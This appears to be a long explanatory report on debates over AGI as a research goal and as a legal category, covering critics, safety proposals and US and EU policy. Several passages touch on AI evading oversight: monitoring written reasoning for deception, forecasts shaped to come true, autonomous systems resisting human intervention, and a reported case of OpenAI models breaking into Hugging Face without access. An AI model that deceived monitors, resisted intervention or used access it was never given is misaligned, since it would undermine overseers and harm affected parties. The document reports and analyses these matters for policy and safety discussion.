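- AI also generated a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which would limit the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones.

Claude is a general-purpose model that customers also use for correspondence and programming. Genewein and colleagues list the other results without separating general systems from specialised ones, so the list alone does not show which kind was responsible.

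At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a general-purpose model overtook Google DeepMind's specialised systems within a year. In 2024, the company reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which it had built for mathematics. In 2025, it reached gold with a version of its general-purpose model, Gemini, that worked in ordinary language.

This is good evidence that one learner can replace several tools, but weaker evidence that ideas from other fields made the difference. A model may solve a problem about fluids because its training data included physics and computer code, or only because it included an enormous amount of mathematics. To find out, a laboratory would have to train a second model on mathematics alone, with the same computing power, and give both models the same problems. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof in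 seconds. Nobody can check a theory of gravity that way, so success with theorems does not guarantee success with the questions that interest Hassabis.

### A goal to organise research around

People who share a distant goal can work on different parts of it without a common plan. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) oppose AGI as the goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, but they recognise that many supporters want one large vision to unify the field. They also accept that a strong consensus may be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change, though they would not assume that AI research needs one.

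The history of the term gives the argument some support. Goertzel had to search for people who were doing relevant research and willing to write a chapter about it for the book, according to MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. A common name made it easier for scattered researchers to find each other, and later to recruit staff and raise money.

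It is harder to say how much of the technical progress came from the goal. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, the kind of limited problem that Bryson defends. OpenAI then trained ever larger transformers on all kinds of text. Its goal of building AGI gave it a reason to keep enlarging them when few others thought this worth the expense.

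### Preparing for the dangers

Supporters also argue that a company that says it intends to build AGI has to explain how it will do so safely. If it described each new model as just another product, it could treat the risks of much more powerful systems as somebody else's responsibility.

The laboratories' documents do contain such plans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older statement of its strategy, cited a clause in the company's Charter about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in the last stages of AGI development. It also argued that safety research needs powerful models to study, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable ones. It added that safety progress would have to speed up relative to capability progress.

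The directors of the DeepMind Institute name cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. In one of the institute's first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must keep an AI's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing the release of frontier models, and Constantin reports that Legg has called the proposal "worth considering".

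A company that names AGI as its goal makes these commitments voluntarily and can change them, so "obliges" is too strong a word. The same OpenAI strategy cited a cap on shareholders' returns as a way to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome, and OpenAI has since abolished the cap. The clause about racing is also weak because somebody has to decide when the last stages of AGI development have begun. Still, a public goal gives outsiders a standard for criticising a company that they would hardly have if it had never mentioned AGI.

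### Why general-purpose AI is only a stage

A research goal has to be something people have not yet achieved. General-purpose AI has existed since at least GPT-3, so it is years out of date as a goal. Google DeepMind puts AGI after AI in a description of its work, which refers to "AI — and ultimately artificial general intelligence".

Genewein and colleagues think the stages differ mainly in breadth. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. By the time a system reaches the median human level on its weakest tasks, it will already far exceed people on its strongest, so the first AGI will be very different from an average person. For example, it might prove theorems better than any mathematician but be only passable at planning a busy week.

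By the same reasoning, AGI is also a stage. Legg and Hutter proposed a continuous scale of intelligence, on which nothing makes progress stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues place artificial superintelligence much further along. As a minimum, they imagine a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes in a tenth of the time or less.

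They describe four ways to get from AGI to that level, which could overlap: enlarging existing systems, discovering a new kind of AI, combining huge numbers of agents, and using AI to improve AI. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the institute, Genewein (2026) argues that such questions are moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. The paper also questions whether AGI will arrive and transform society in one step, because progress might continue or even accelerate. It presents a series of transformations as more likely, which somewhat weakens the case for preparing around a single named event.

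In another of the institute's essays, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, rather than as a single machine. In that case, no individual model would ever qualify as AGI, and a laboratory that tested its models one at a time could fail to detect it.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to preserve human control. The Charter requires AGI to outperform humans but sets no limit on the margin.

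### Is the goal too vague?

Critics say that nobody knows what AGI is. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Even Pei Wang, who helped revive AGI as a research goal, thinks no regulation could fit every definition of the term.

Supporters can reply that a destination can be clear from a distance and less clear up close. A driver three hundred kilometres from Paris knows which way the city is. Closer in, the driver may struggle to say whether a particular suburb is part of Paris, but was still heading towards a real place.

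The reply fits the history well. In 2007 it made no difference whether AGI meant matching the median person or the whole range of human abilities, because no program came close to either. The choice of definition began to matter only when systems met some definitions and not others. Altman said similarly in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would disagree even about the year it arrived. Genewein and colleagues also accept a rough description, because they only need to distinguish AGI clearly from superintelligence.

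An imprecise definition of AGI is harmless if the term only sets a direction for research, but it matters a great deal if reaching AGI triggers a consequence. OpenAI attached such consequences in its clause about racing and in its contract with Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI by an amount of profit.

The reply also assumes that everyone has the same goal. When AI was far from meeting either OpenAI's definition or that of the DeepMind Institute's directors, almost any improvement served both. As AI gets closer, the definitions lead to different work. A laboratory that followed OpenAI's Charter could leave out a human ability that nobody would pay for, but one that wanted every capability of the brain would have to include it.

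## The case for practical goals in place of AGI

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, think the vagueness of AGI as a goal does damage long before anyone achieves it, whereas supporters can accept a vague goal as long as it sends researchers in roughly the right direction. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Blili-Hamelin says the paper began in spring 2023, when the computer scientist Talia Ringer invited a large group to write a critique of AGI together. They addressed it to technical researchers, who often have little interest in debates about big words.

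### Six traps

The paper describes six "traps" that keep a field from choosing its goals well. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who share a word assume they share an aim. An investor and a physicist can both support AGI while one pictures a cheaper workforce and the other a scientific instrument. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to the disagreement itself. Researchers who study fairness in AI, for example, know that some mathematical definitions of fairness contradict each other, so they argue openly about which to use. With AGI, people tend not to have that argument because the shared word hides their disagreement.

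A vague goal also weakens experiments. To show that a model understands language, a researcher needs a test that measures understanding, and experts still dispute whether the usual tests do. If the aim is general intelligence, almost any good result can count as progress. Many papers report that a new method scored higher on a benchmark but didn't state beforehand what result would have counted as failure. Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author, told Hendrix that AI developers ask whether a system works, whereas a scientist also asks whether it works for the expected reason. He drew on the work of Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied the builders of expert systems, an older kind of AI that followed hand-written rules.

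The paper's example of "presuming value-neutrality" is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter expressed in a formula. They had to decide that simple environments should count the most and that intelligence consists in earning reward, even though the formula looks objective. Other people could reasonably choose differently, and their reasons might be ethical or political as well as technical.

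A field can also adopt goals because of luck or money, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "goal lottery". Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, then returned to them in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also count OpenAI's economic definition of AGI as an example, because the most profitable work may not be the most useful to science or society. They give the pursuit of record benchmark scores as another, and are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, because press attention has encouraged researchers to chase records on it too.

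"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for a shortcut that creates more work later. A developer who advertises a product for every purpose can put off deciding what it should do, for whom and how well. The paper lists eight meanings of generality, including the number of tasks, the variety of data and success on material absent from training. Engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, but a product for every purpose has no standard conditions. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, traces the problem to training data. Developers mix newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, call the result "general", and then can't predict what the model will do because they never examined the data.

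This criticism applies to general-purpose AI as much as to AGI. The AI Act requires developers to do some of the postponed work, such as documentation, but it doesn't specify what a model should be good at.

The remaining trap is "normalized exclusion", which concerns who chooses the goals. Training the largest models costs more than leading universities can afford, which gives companies an advantage in setting the direction of research. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A communication aid for a few thousand disabled people would hardly affect that figure, however much it improved their lives. Mitchell once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help particular people.

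Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the paper's discussion of bad science exists independently of AGI. The paper uses examples and reasoning to argue that AGI makes these problems worse. It does not compare groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that don't, so the size of the effect is unknown. The mathematical results of 2026 can support either side. Each concerned a precisely stated problem, the sort of specific goal the critics want, but some of the best-known results came from a company that had set out to build AGI.

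### Specific, plural and inclusive goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in highly specific language. For example, a team might aim to reduce the number of fractures that a hospital's night staff miss on X-rays without causing more false alarms. The hospital could then check whether the team had succeeded, which it could not do if the aim were "medical intelligence". Mitchell similarly advises policymakers to ask what a technology is supposed to be useful for and what its developer must demonstrate for each use.

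The paper also recommends pursuing many goals by many routes, with computing power spread more evenly among different approaches. It calls for more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, people affected by the technology and the workers who label training data.

These remedies have a drawback that the paper does not consider. A committee that had to approve each purpose in advance might never have funded GPT-3. Dividing computing power evenly could also leave every project with too little to train a large model. A research funder can reduce this risk by supporting some open-ended work, but must then accept a goal less specific than the X-ray team's.

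Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather drop AGI as a goal than define it better. They argue that a single vision for the whole field conflicts with pluralism, and they doubt that any definition can strip the words "general" and "intelligence" of their associations, which help companies and governments ask for more power and money. They do credit Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework with separating several disagreements that earlier definitions had mixed together, and they concede that such work might avoid the traps.

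If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI could say that its mission already includes it. They defend it by arguing that researchers can use established methods to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients, scholars or customers.

### A label with commercial uses

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more political argument in *The Myth of AGI* (2025). They describe the term as a vague name for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think it helps executives attract billions in private and public money while avoiding responsibility for what they do now. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, although his company was pursuing it.

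Hanna and Bender's evidence consists mostly of promises about AGI. At the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" while helping to launch Stargate, a plan to build data centres. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had suggested that people need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. They also blame such promises for a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

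In each case, a future benefit that nobody can check is used to justify present drawbacks that people can see. This is a good reason to distrust an executive who invokes AGI to ask for a subsidy or an exemption, but it is a poor guide to whether AGI is possible, because a company can also profit from a correct prediction. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That describes how developers first train them but leaves out the range of work that the training makes possible.

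Mitchell told Hendrix in March 2025 that companies had a massive incentive to declare AGI achieved because of the money they had already spent on it. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 gave AGI less prominence, and Legg said it was too early to declare its arrival. A vague promise of AGI may be worth more to a company than a claim to have achieved it, since customers and courts can test the claim.

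### No milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that a system may soon meet some definition of AGI, but argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that nothing in particular will follow. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion showed that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and whose use soon changed world politics. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect.

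Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable mainly because growth continued for so long. They apply the same reasoning to competition between the United States and China. If adoption takes decades, a lead of a few months in building models matters little, and the country that puts AI to better use will gain more.

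They also find fault with each common way of defining AGI. OpenAI's economic definition describes the state of the world more than a machine. Whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. Definitions based on humanlike understanding require knowledge of a system's inner workings that researchers lack. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that do well on benchmarks.

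On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (how well it solves the tasks people give it) from its power (its ability to change its surroundings). A model may be capable of making a bank transfer, but it has no power over the money until somebody gives it access to an account. They argue that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability, and that companies have strong business reasons to supervise it, which regulation can reinforce. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they want early-warning systems for it. They say no definition of AGI captures this danger, because AGI and self-improving AI could each arrive without the other.

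The argument about adoption is strongest for hospitals, factories and courts, where equipment and rules change slowly. It is weaker for work already done on computers, because a firm can buy access to a better model the day it comes out. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is an exception to the claim that a declaration of AGI would have no consequences for business.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, also wants people to stop using the term. She wrote in 2026 that "AGI" had stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was plainly general in a way earlier AI had not been. She says people coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" instead of dropping the word, and ironically calls the new term "obviously a totally different thing". Toner would replace AGI with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs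 people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones are as specific as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could ask, but they are more dramatic than most definitions of AGI, so giving up the term does not commit anyone to near-term goals.

### Broad usefulness without a single agent

Some researchers want AI that can help with almost anything but do not want one autonomous machine that does it all. While at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as a way to separate the two. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that most studies of superintelligence instead imagine a single rational agent with goals of its own.

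LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers a bounded result for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program is a service because it receives a text, returns a translation and stops. An AGI agent in Drexler's sense pursues an open-ended goal for as long as it runs.

Suppose a company wants a new antibiotic. One service reads the literature and lists promising molecules, another predicts which are toxic, and a third looks for flaws in the plan. People choose among the results and decide what to do next. If the company needs a service that doesn't exist, it can use other services to develop it, because AI research is also a set of tasks. The collection becomes comprehensive in this way, and it could eventually exceed human ability in every field. Drexler uses "comprehensive" for the breadth that "general" describes in AGI. That breadth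 belongs to the whole collection, so no individual service has to be general or have goals of its own.

Language models only partly fit this picture. A request to a chatbot is a bounded service, since the model answers and then waits. But one general-purpose model now handles translation, criticism and planning, while the antibiotic example might suggest three separate programs. A company that relies on one model for all three loses some protection, because a flaw in the model could affect both the plan and the check on it.

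Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose removing agency from the model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty, so the system should report a probability when the evidence does not support a firm answer.

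Keeping such a system passive takes some care, because a prediction can change what it predicts. If people trust an AI that forecasts a run on a bank, they may withdraw their money and cause the run. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that come true because people read them. Bengio and his co-authors therefore suggest a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. They would also restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

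A Scientist AI could help researchers develop and test hypotheses, or serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Another proposed use is designing superintelligent AI more safely than agents could. The Scientist AI proposal therefore still aims for highly capable AI while limiting its autonomy, whereas Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question whether the field should pursue general capability as its goal.

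### Goals that policymakers have set

Governments and international bodies that work with the category of general-purpose AI have more ordinary goals than AGI. They want models to be reliable across tasks, because a model that performs well on average may still fail at the job a customer needs. They want firms that build on a model to know its limits, which is why the AI Act requires documentation for those firms. They also want better tests and wider use.

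The case for better tests appears in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which Lee Tiedrich published on the OECD's AI website in July 2026. It is an expert's post and does not represent the OECD's official views. The gap is the difference between how a system performs in a test and how it performs in use. Tiedrich's five steps are:

- Balance standard tests with versions for particular languages, cultures and uses.
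- Test throughout a system's life, in realistic settings as well as the laboratory.
- Train qualified examiners and explain results to different audiences, without exposing companies' secrets.
- Fit the test to the organisation's role, since a model's developer and a firm that builds on it need to check different things.
- Develop the tests with industry, governments, academics and civil society, and build on work already under way.

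Much of this work has begun. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, other governments followed, and Tiedrich now counts eleven jurisdictions with such bodies. South Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents leak data. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. None of these efforts requires agreement on what AGI is. However, the roadmap is less specific than Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like. It sets no deadlines or required levels of performance, so nobody could tell when the gap had closed.

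The OECD's own capability indicators are more concrete. Its *From PISA to AI* asks whether a score of 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, means that a model is ready for use throughout the economy, and answers that nobody really knows. The indicators instead describe what AI can do "accurately and consistently" at each level, in terms that an education ministry can compare with human skills. In 2026 the OECD team planned to update the ratings and link them to job tasks, according to its post on a European Commission forum. The OECD also presents the indicators as a cautious way to measure progress towards AGI and check companies' claims about it, so they can serve both people who reject AGI as a goal and people who pursue it.

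The EU often combines research funding with adoption policy. GenAI4EU, an initiative that draws on the Horizon Europe research programme, supports generative AI for particular industries and public services. A May 2026 article on the OECD's AI website describes the EU's efforts to use AI in healthcare, manufacturing, mobility and farming. The EU has also set a target for 75% of its companies to use cloud computing, data analytics or AI by 2030.

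That target is easy to measure but is a poor measure of benefit. A company that stores its files in the cloud counts towards it without using any AI, and one that buys a chatbot its staff ignore counts as much as one that halves its error rate. By the standards of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a numerical target can be as poorly justified as a grand vision. A better goal for a hospital would specify the outcome for patients and leave open whether to use AI to achieve it.

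### What AI researchers preferred in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students. North America had 53% of the respondents, Asia 20% and Europe 19%.

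In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. When asked to choose between two priorities, 77% chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly.

These percentages may not describe all 475 people, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with physical bodies. If a share in that range chose AGI, the figures would come from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to select it.

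The wording also favoured caution, since few researchers would say they wanted an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone building AGI could also want an acceptable balance. Other answers suggest the majority did not want to abandon the goal of AGI. The Decoder reported that 70% opposed pausing AGI research, while 82% thought AGI should be under public control if private companies built it.

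The result on scaling is more dated than the result on priorities. The respondents answered before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and developers have since relied more on additional training and on computation at the time of use. It is unclear whether respondents would have counted these methods as scaling up current approaches. A preference for managing risk does not depend on any forecast, so later progress could have strengthened it.

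### Do distant risks distract from present harms?

Many supporters of practical goals fear that talk of AGI distracts from the people AI is already harming. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the industry's power, argues that the apparent inevitability of AGI gives governments an excuse not to act. Regulation seems pointless if another company will build AGI whenever one doesn't, even while existing AI affects millions of people.

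The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about AI. Some headlines presented it as a catastrophic risk to humanity, others described immediate problems such as bias, and others emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much various dangers concerned them.

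Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with. Hoes said in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems".

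The experiments are good evidence about what ordinary readers worry about shortly after seeing a few headlines, but weaker evidence about governments and funders. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings on extinction has less time for one on welfare algorithms. Researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and staff over several years to test whether one concern displaces the other. In the ethics chapter of AAAI's report, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell call the split between the two groups artificial, and 56% of the respondents on that subject wanted the groups to coordinate more.

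### From tools to agents

A more serious difficulty for this camp is that customers may not want AI to remain a tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that an AI that must wait for a person to approve each step will lose to one that acts by itself. He added that an AI becomes more capable when it can choose its own actions, such as which information to look up next.

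OpenAI's products followed this path. In 2023 ChatGPT could use outside tools if its instructions described them. By 2025 OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o3 model to search the web and run other tools as part of its reasoning. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor described this change and noted that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, though the task seems trivial for a person.

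In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan explained why. An agent has to learn to handle unusual cases, and often it can learn this only in real organisations doing real work. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked him whether skills from fields with plentiful data might transfer to jobs like travel booking, so that developers would not need to train an agent separately for each job.

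By the end of 2026, large companies were selling agents for all kinds of everyday errands. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month in December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and buy things through any account the user connects. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

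Zuckerberg's figure counts accounts, so it does not show how often the agents succeed or whether they make anyone more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that the economic effects will take decades. But their advice to keep AI a tool, without the power to act unsupervised, now conflicts with what some of the largest technology companies sell. Their distinction between capability and power also assumes that people decide how much power a system gets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used their capabilities to break into Hugging Face, where nobody had given them access.

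Drexler expected agents to be one product among many, so Dots and Muse do not refute his account of how AI could become comprehensive. They do make the boundary of a service harder to maintain, because an agent that watches someone's inbox all year has no natural stopping point. Bengio's guardrail suits this market better because it is meant to check agents that other people have built. Companies would still have to install it and accept the delay when it blocks an action that a customer wants.

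## The case for naming AGI and superintelligence in law

The shift from tools to agents can make a model more dangerous without changing its legal category in the EU. A model that only answers questions and one that can run a business for weeks are both general-purpose if they can do a wide range of tasks, because Article 3(63) of the AI Act does not mention autonomy. Some safety advocates therefore want laws to name AGI or superintelligence, which the laboratories are trying to build, and to set limits before anyone builds it.

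Part of their case is that legislation takes years. The European Commission proposed its rules for high-risk AI in April 2021, and the main ones will not apply until December 2027. If lawmakers waited for AGI to reach the market and then worked at the same speed, companies could sell it for more than six years before the rules took effect. A category based on current products can also make each new model look like a modest update, which hides where developers are heading.

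### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal without supervision, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He argues that people can generally control AI that is strong in only one or two of these properties, and that the most serious dangers come from combining all three.

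AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting molecular structures, but that is all it does. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. An ordinary chatbot can discuss almost anything, but it stops after each answer. It might explain how to steal money and use it to rent computers, but a person would have to carry out the plan. A system that combined high capability, autonomy and generality could make the plan, carry it out and revise it when people tried to intervene. The same combination would let AI replace employees instead of assisting them, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to build it.

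In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform at expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. No individual could meet that standard, and he considers a large group of top experts the nearest human equivalent. He avoids a single "human level" because people differ enormously in any given skill, and an AI may be far above them in one skill and below them in another. He calls weaker systems "human-competitive" or "expert-competitive" general-purpose AI.

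Autonomy is probably the hardest of the three properties to write into a law, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software that gives it tools and repeatedly prompts it for the next step. A legal test of only the product on sale would miss this, so the test would have to cover what the model could do once someone had added such software.

### The limits Aguirre proposes

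Aguirre wants governments to set firm limits on AI, as they have for nuclear and space weapons. He would cap training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. He would also limit how fast a system can run to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that AI companies bought in 2023. At that speed, a training run would reach the compute cap in about four months.

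Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties a system was strong in. For a system strong in two, the developer would have to register it before training and get a safety case approved before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. For a system expected to be strong in all three, a government would have to approve the safety plan before training began. Developers of such systems would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. This would give companies a financial reason to leave one property out.

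The training cap has become a weaker safeguard as developers have learned to do more with less computing power. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. He writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, a tenth of Aguirre's cap. A developer might therefore build AGI without reaching the cap. The rules based on properties would still apply, but they require measuring autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is much harder than counting operations.

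### Should the public judge the goal?

LawAI's democratic argument for using terms like AGI does not depend on AGI being near, or even possible. Companies say they are trying to build it, and the public can ask whether they should. Similarly, residents can reasonably object to a planned chemical plant next door even if they doubt the firm will ever finish it. A debate limited to products already on sale starts too late, because by then the company has chosen its goal and spent the money.

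LawAI adds that these terms are technology-neutral because they describe a result rather than a method. California's law for frontier models depends on training with broad data and a particular amount of compute, whereas a rule about AGI could also cover a system built in a completely different way.

Naming AGI in law can also make it seem inevitable. Once officials start preparing for AGI, they may stop asking whether anyone should build it and discuss only how to cope with it. LawAI calls this technological determinism. In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described superintelligence as "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They argued that because costs were falling and the number of developers was growing, stopping it would require something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Their argument left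 little room for a decision not to proceed.

The objection is weaker when a law bans something or requires permission for it, because the legislature is then treating it as a choice.

LawAI also warns that politicians may dismiss AGI as science fiction, which can delay regulation even if they are wrong. In many countries, courts interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might associate "superintelligence" with a conscious machine from a film, while the experts who drafted the law meant software that outperforms people at research.

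LawAI is more accepting of vague terms, since countries have environmental policies even though nobody has a settled definition of "the environment". This comparison supports using the term AGI in public debate more than using it to impose duties. Environmental laws that bind companies usually specify a substance and a quantity, such as milligrams of lead per litre of water. An AI law could name AGI in its statement of purpose but attach its duties to something a company can measure.

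### "Highly capable general-purpose AI"

Some people who worry about extreme risks avoid the word AGI when they talk to governments. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people trying to influence AI policy, uses "advanced AI" as its default term. According to the guide, "general-purpose AI" might sound less speculative than AGI and has weaker links with OpenAI, which could help or hurt depending on the context. But "general-purpose AI" covers both GPT-4 and a hypothetical AGI, so the guide suggests "highly capable general-purpose AI" for systems that are both general and powerful. LawAI similarly suggests adding "highly-capable" to "foundation model".

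The longer phrase also separates breadth ("general-purpose") from skill ("highly capable"), which the term AGI combines. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, regretted the company's emphasis on AGI because the term stresses generality above everything else. He considered GPT-3 general, but nobody wanted to call it AGI because it lacked human-level competence.

Another reason to avoid the term "AGI" is that it suggests a single point at which AI becomes catastrophic. One policy specialist quoted in the guide prefers to talk about risks from "increasingly advanced" systems. The guide also mentions a worry that publicity about AGI could encourage more people to build it, though by 2026 most potential builders have presumably heard of it.

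"Highly capable" still needs a threshold. One based on comparison with rival models would have the same gap as some definitions of "frontier model". If the law instead sets a fixed level of ability, lawmakers have to choose the tests, which is much the same problem as defining AGI. The phrase is more useful for getting ministers' attention than for deciding which companies have to comply.

### AGI in an American defence law

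The United States has put the term AGI into a statute. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. A Senate bill had called it the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket. The compromise between the two chambers renamed it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but kept AGI as part of its work, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

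The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) four times. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve" AGI, study technologies that could enable it, and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and how to defend against its use. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

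Section 1535 also does not define "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", for which the committee must plan guardrails and ways for people to override the system. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) paraphrase the phrase as advanced AI and AGI in *The NDAA*, a commentary for LawAI. But if "general purpose" has its European meaning, the guardrails should also cover chatbots that the Pentagon already uses. Even specialists in AI law can therefore read "general purpose" AI as AGI.

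The ambiguity does little harm here because the section only orders officials to study and plan, so no company has to work out whether its product is AGI. The committee's limited resources may be a bigger problem. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it. Its report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027.

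### A bill that defines superintelligence

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might plausibly evade human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three conditions.

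These conditions are close to Aguirre's three properties, with self-modification added. The phrase about easy modification covers chatbots that a developer could turn into agents. Many researchers describe AI that can "match or exceed" people in most domains as AGI, so the bill's threshold is much lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests.

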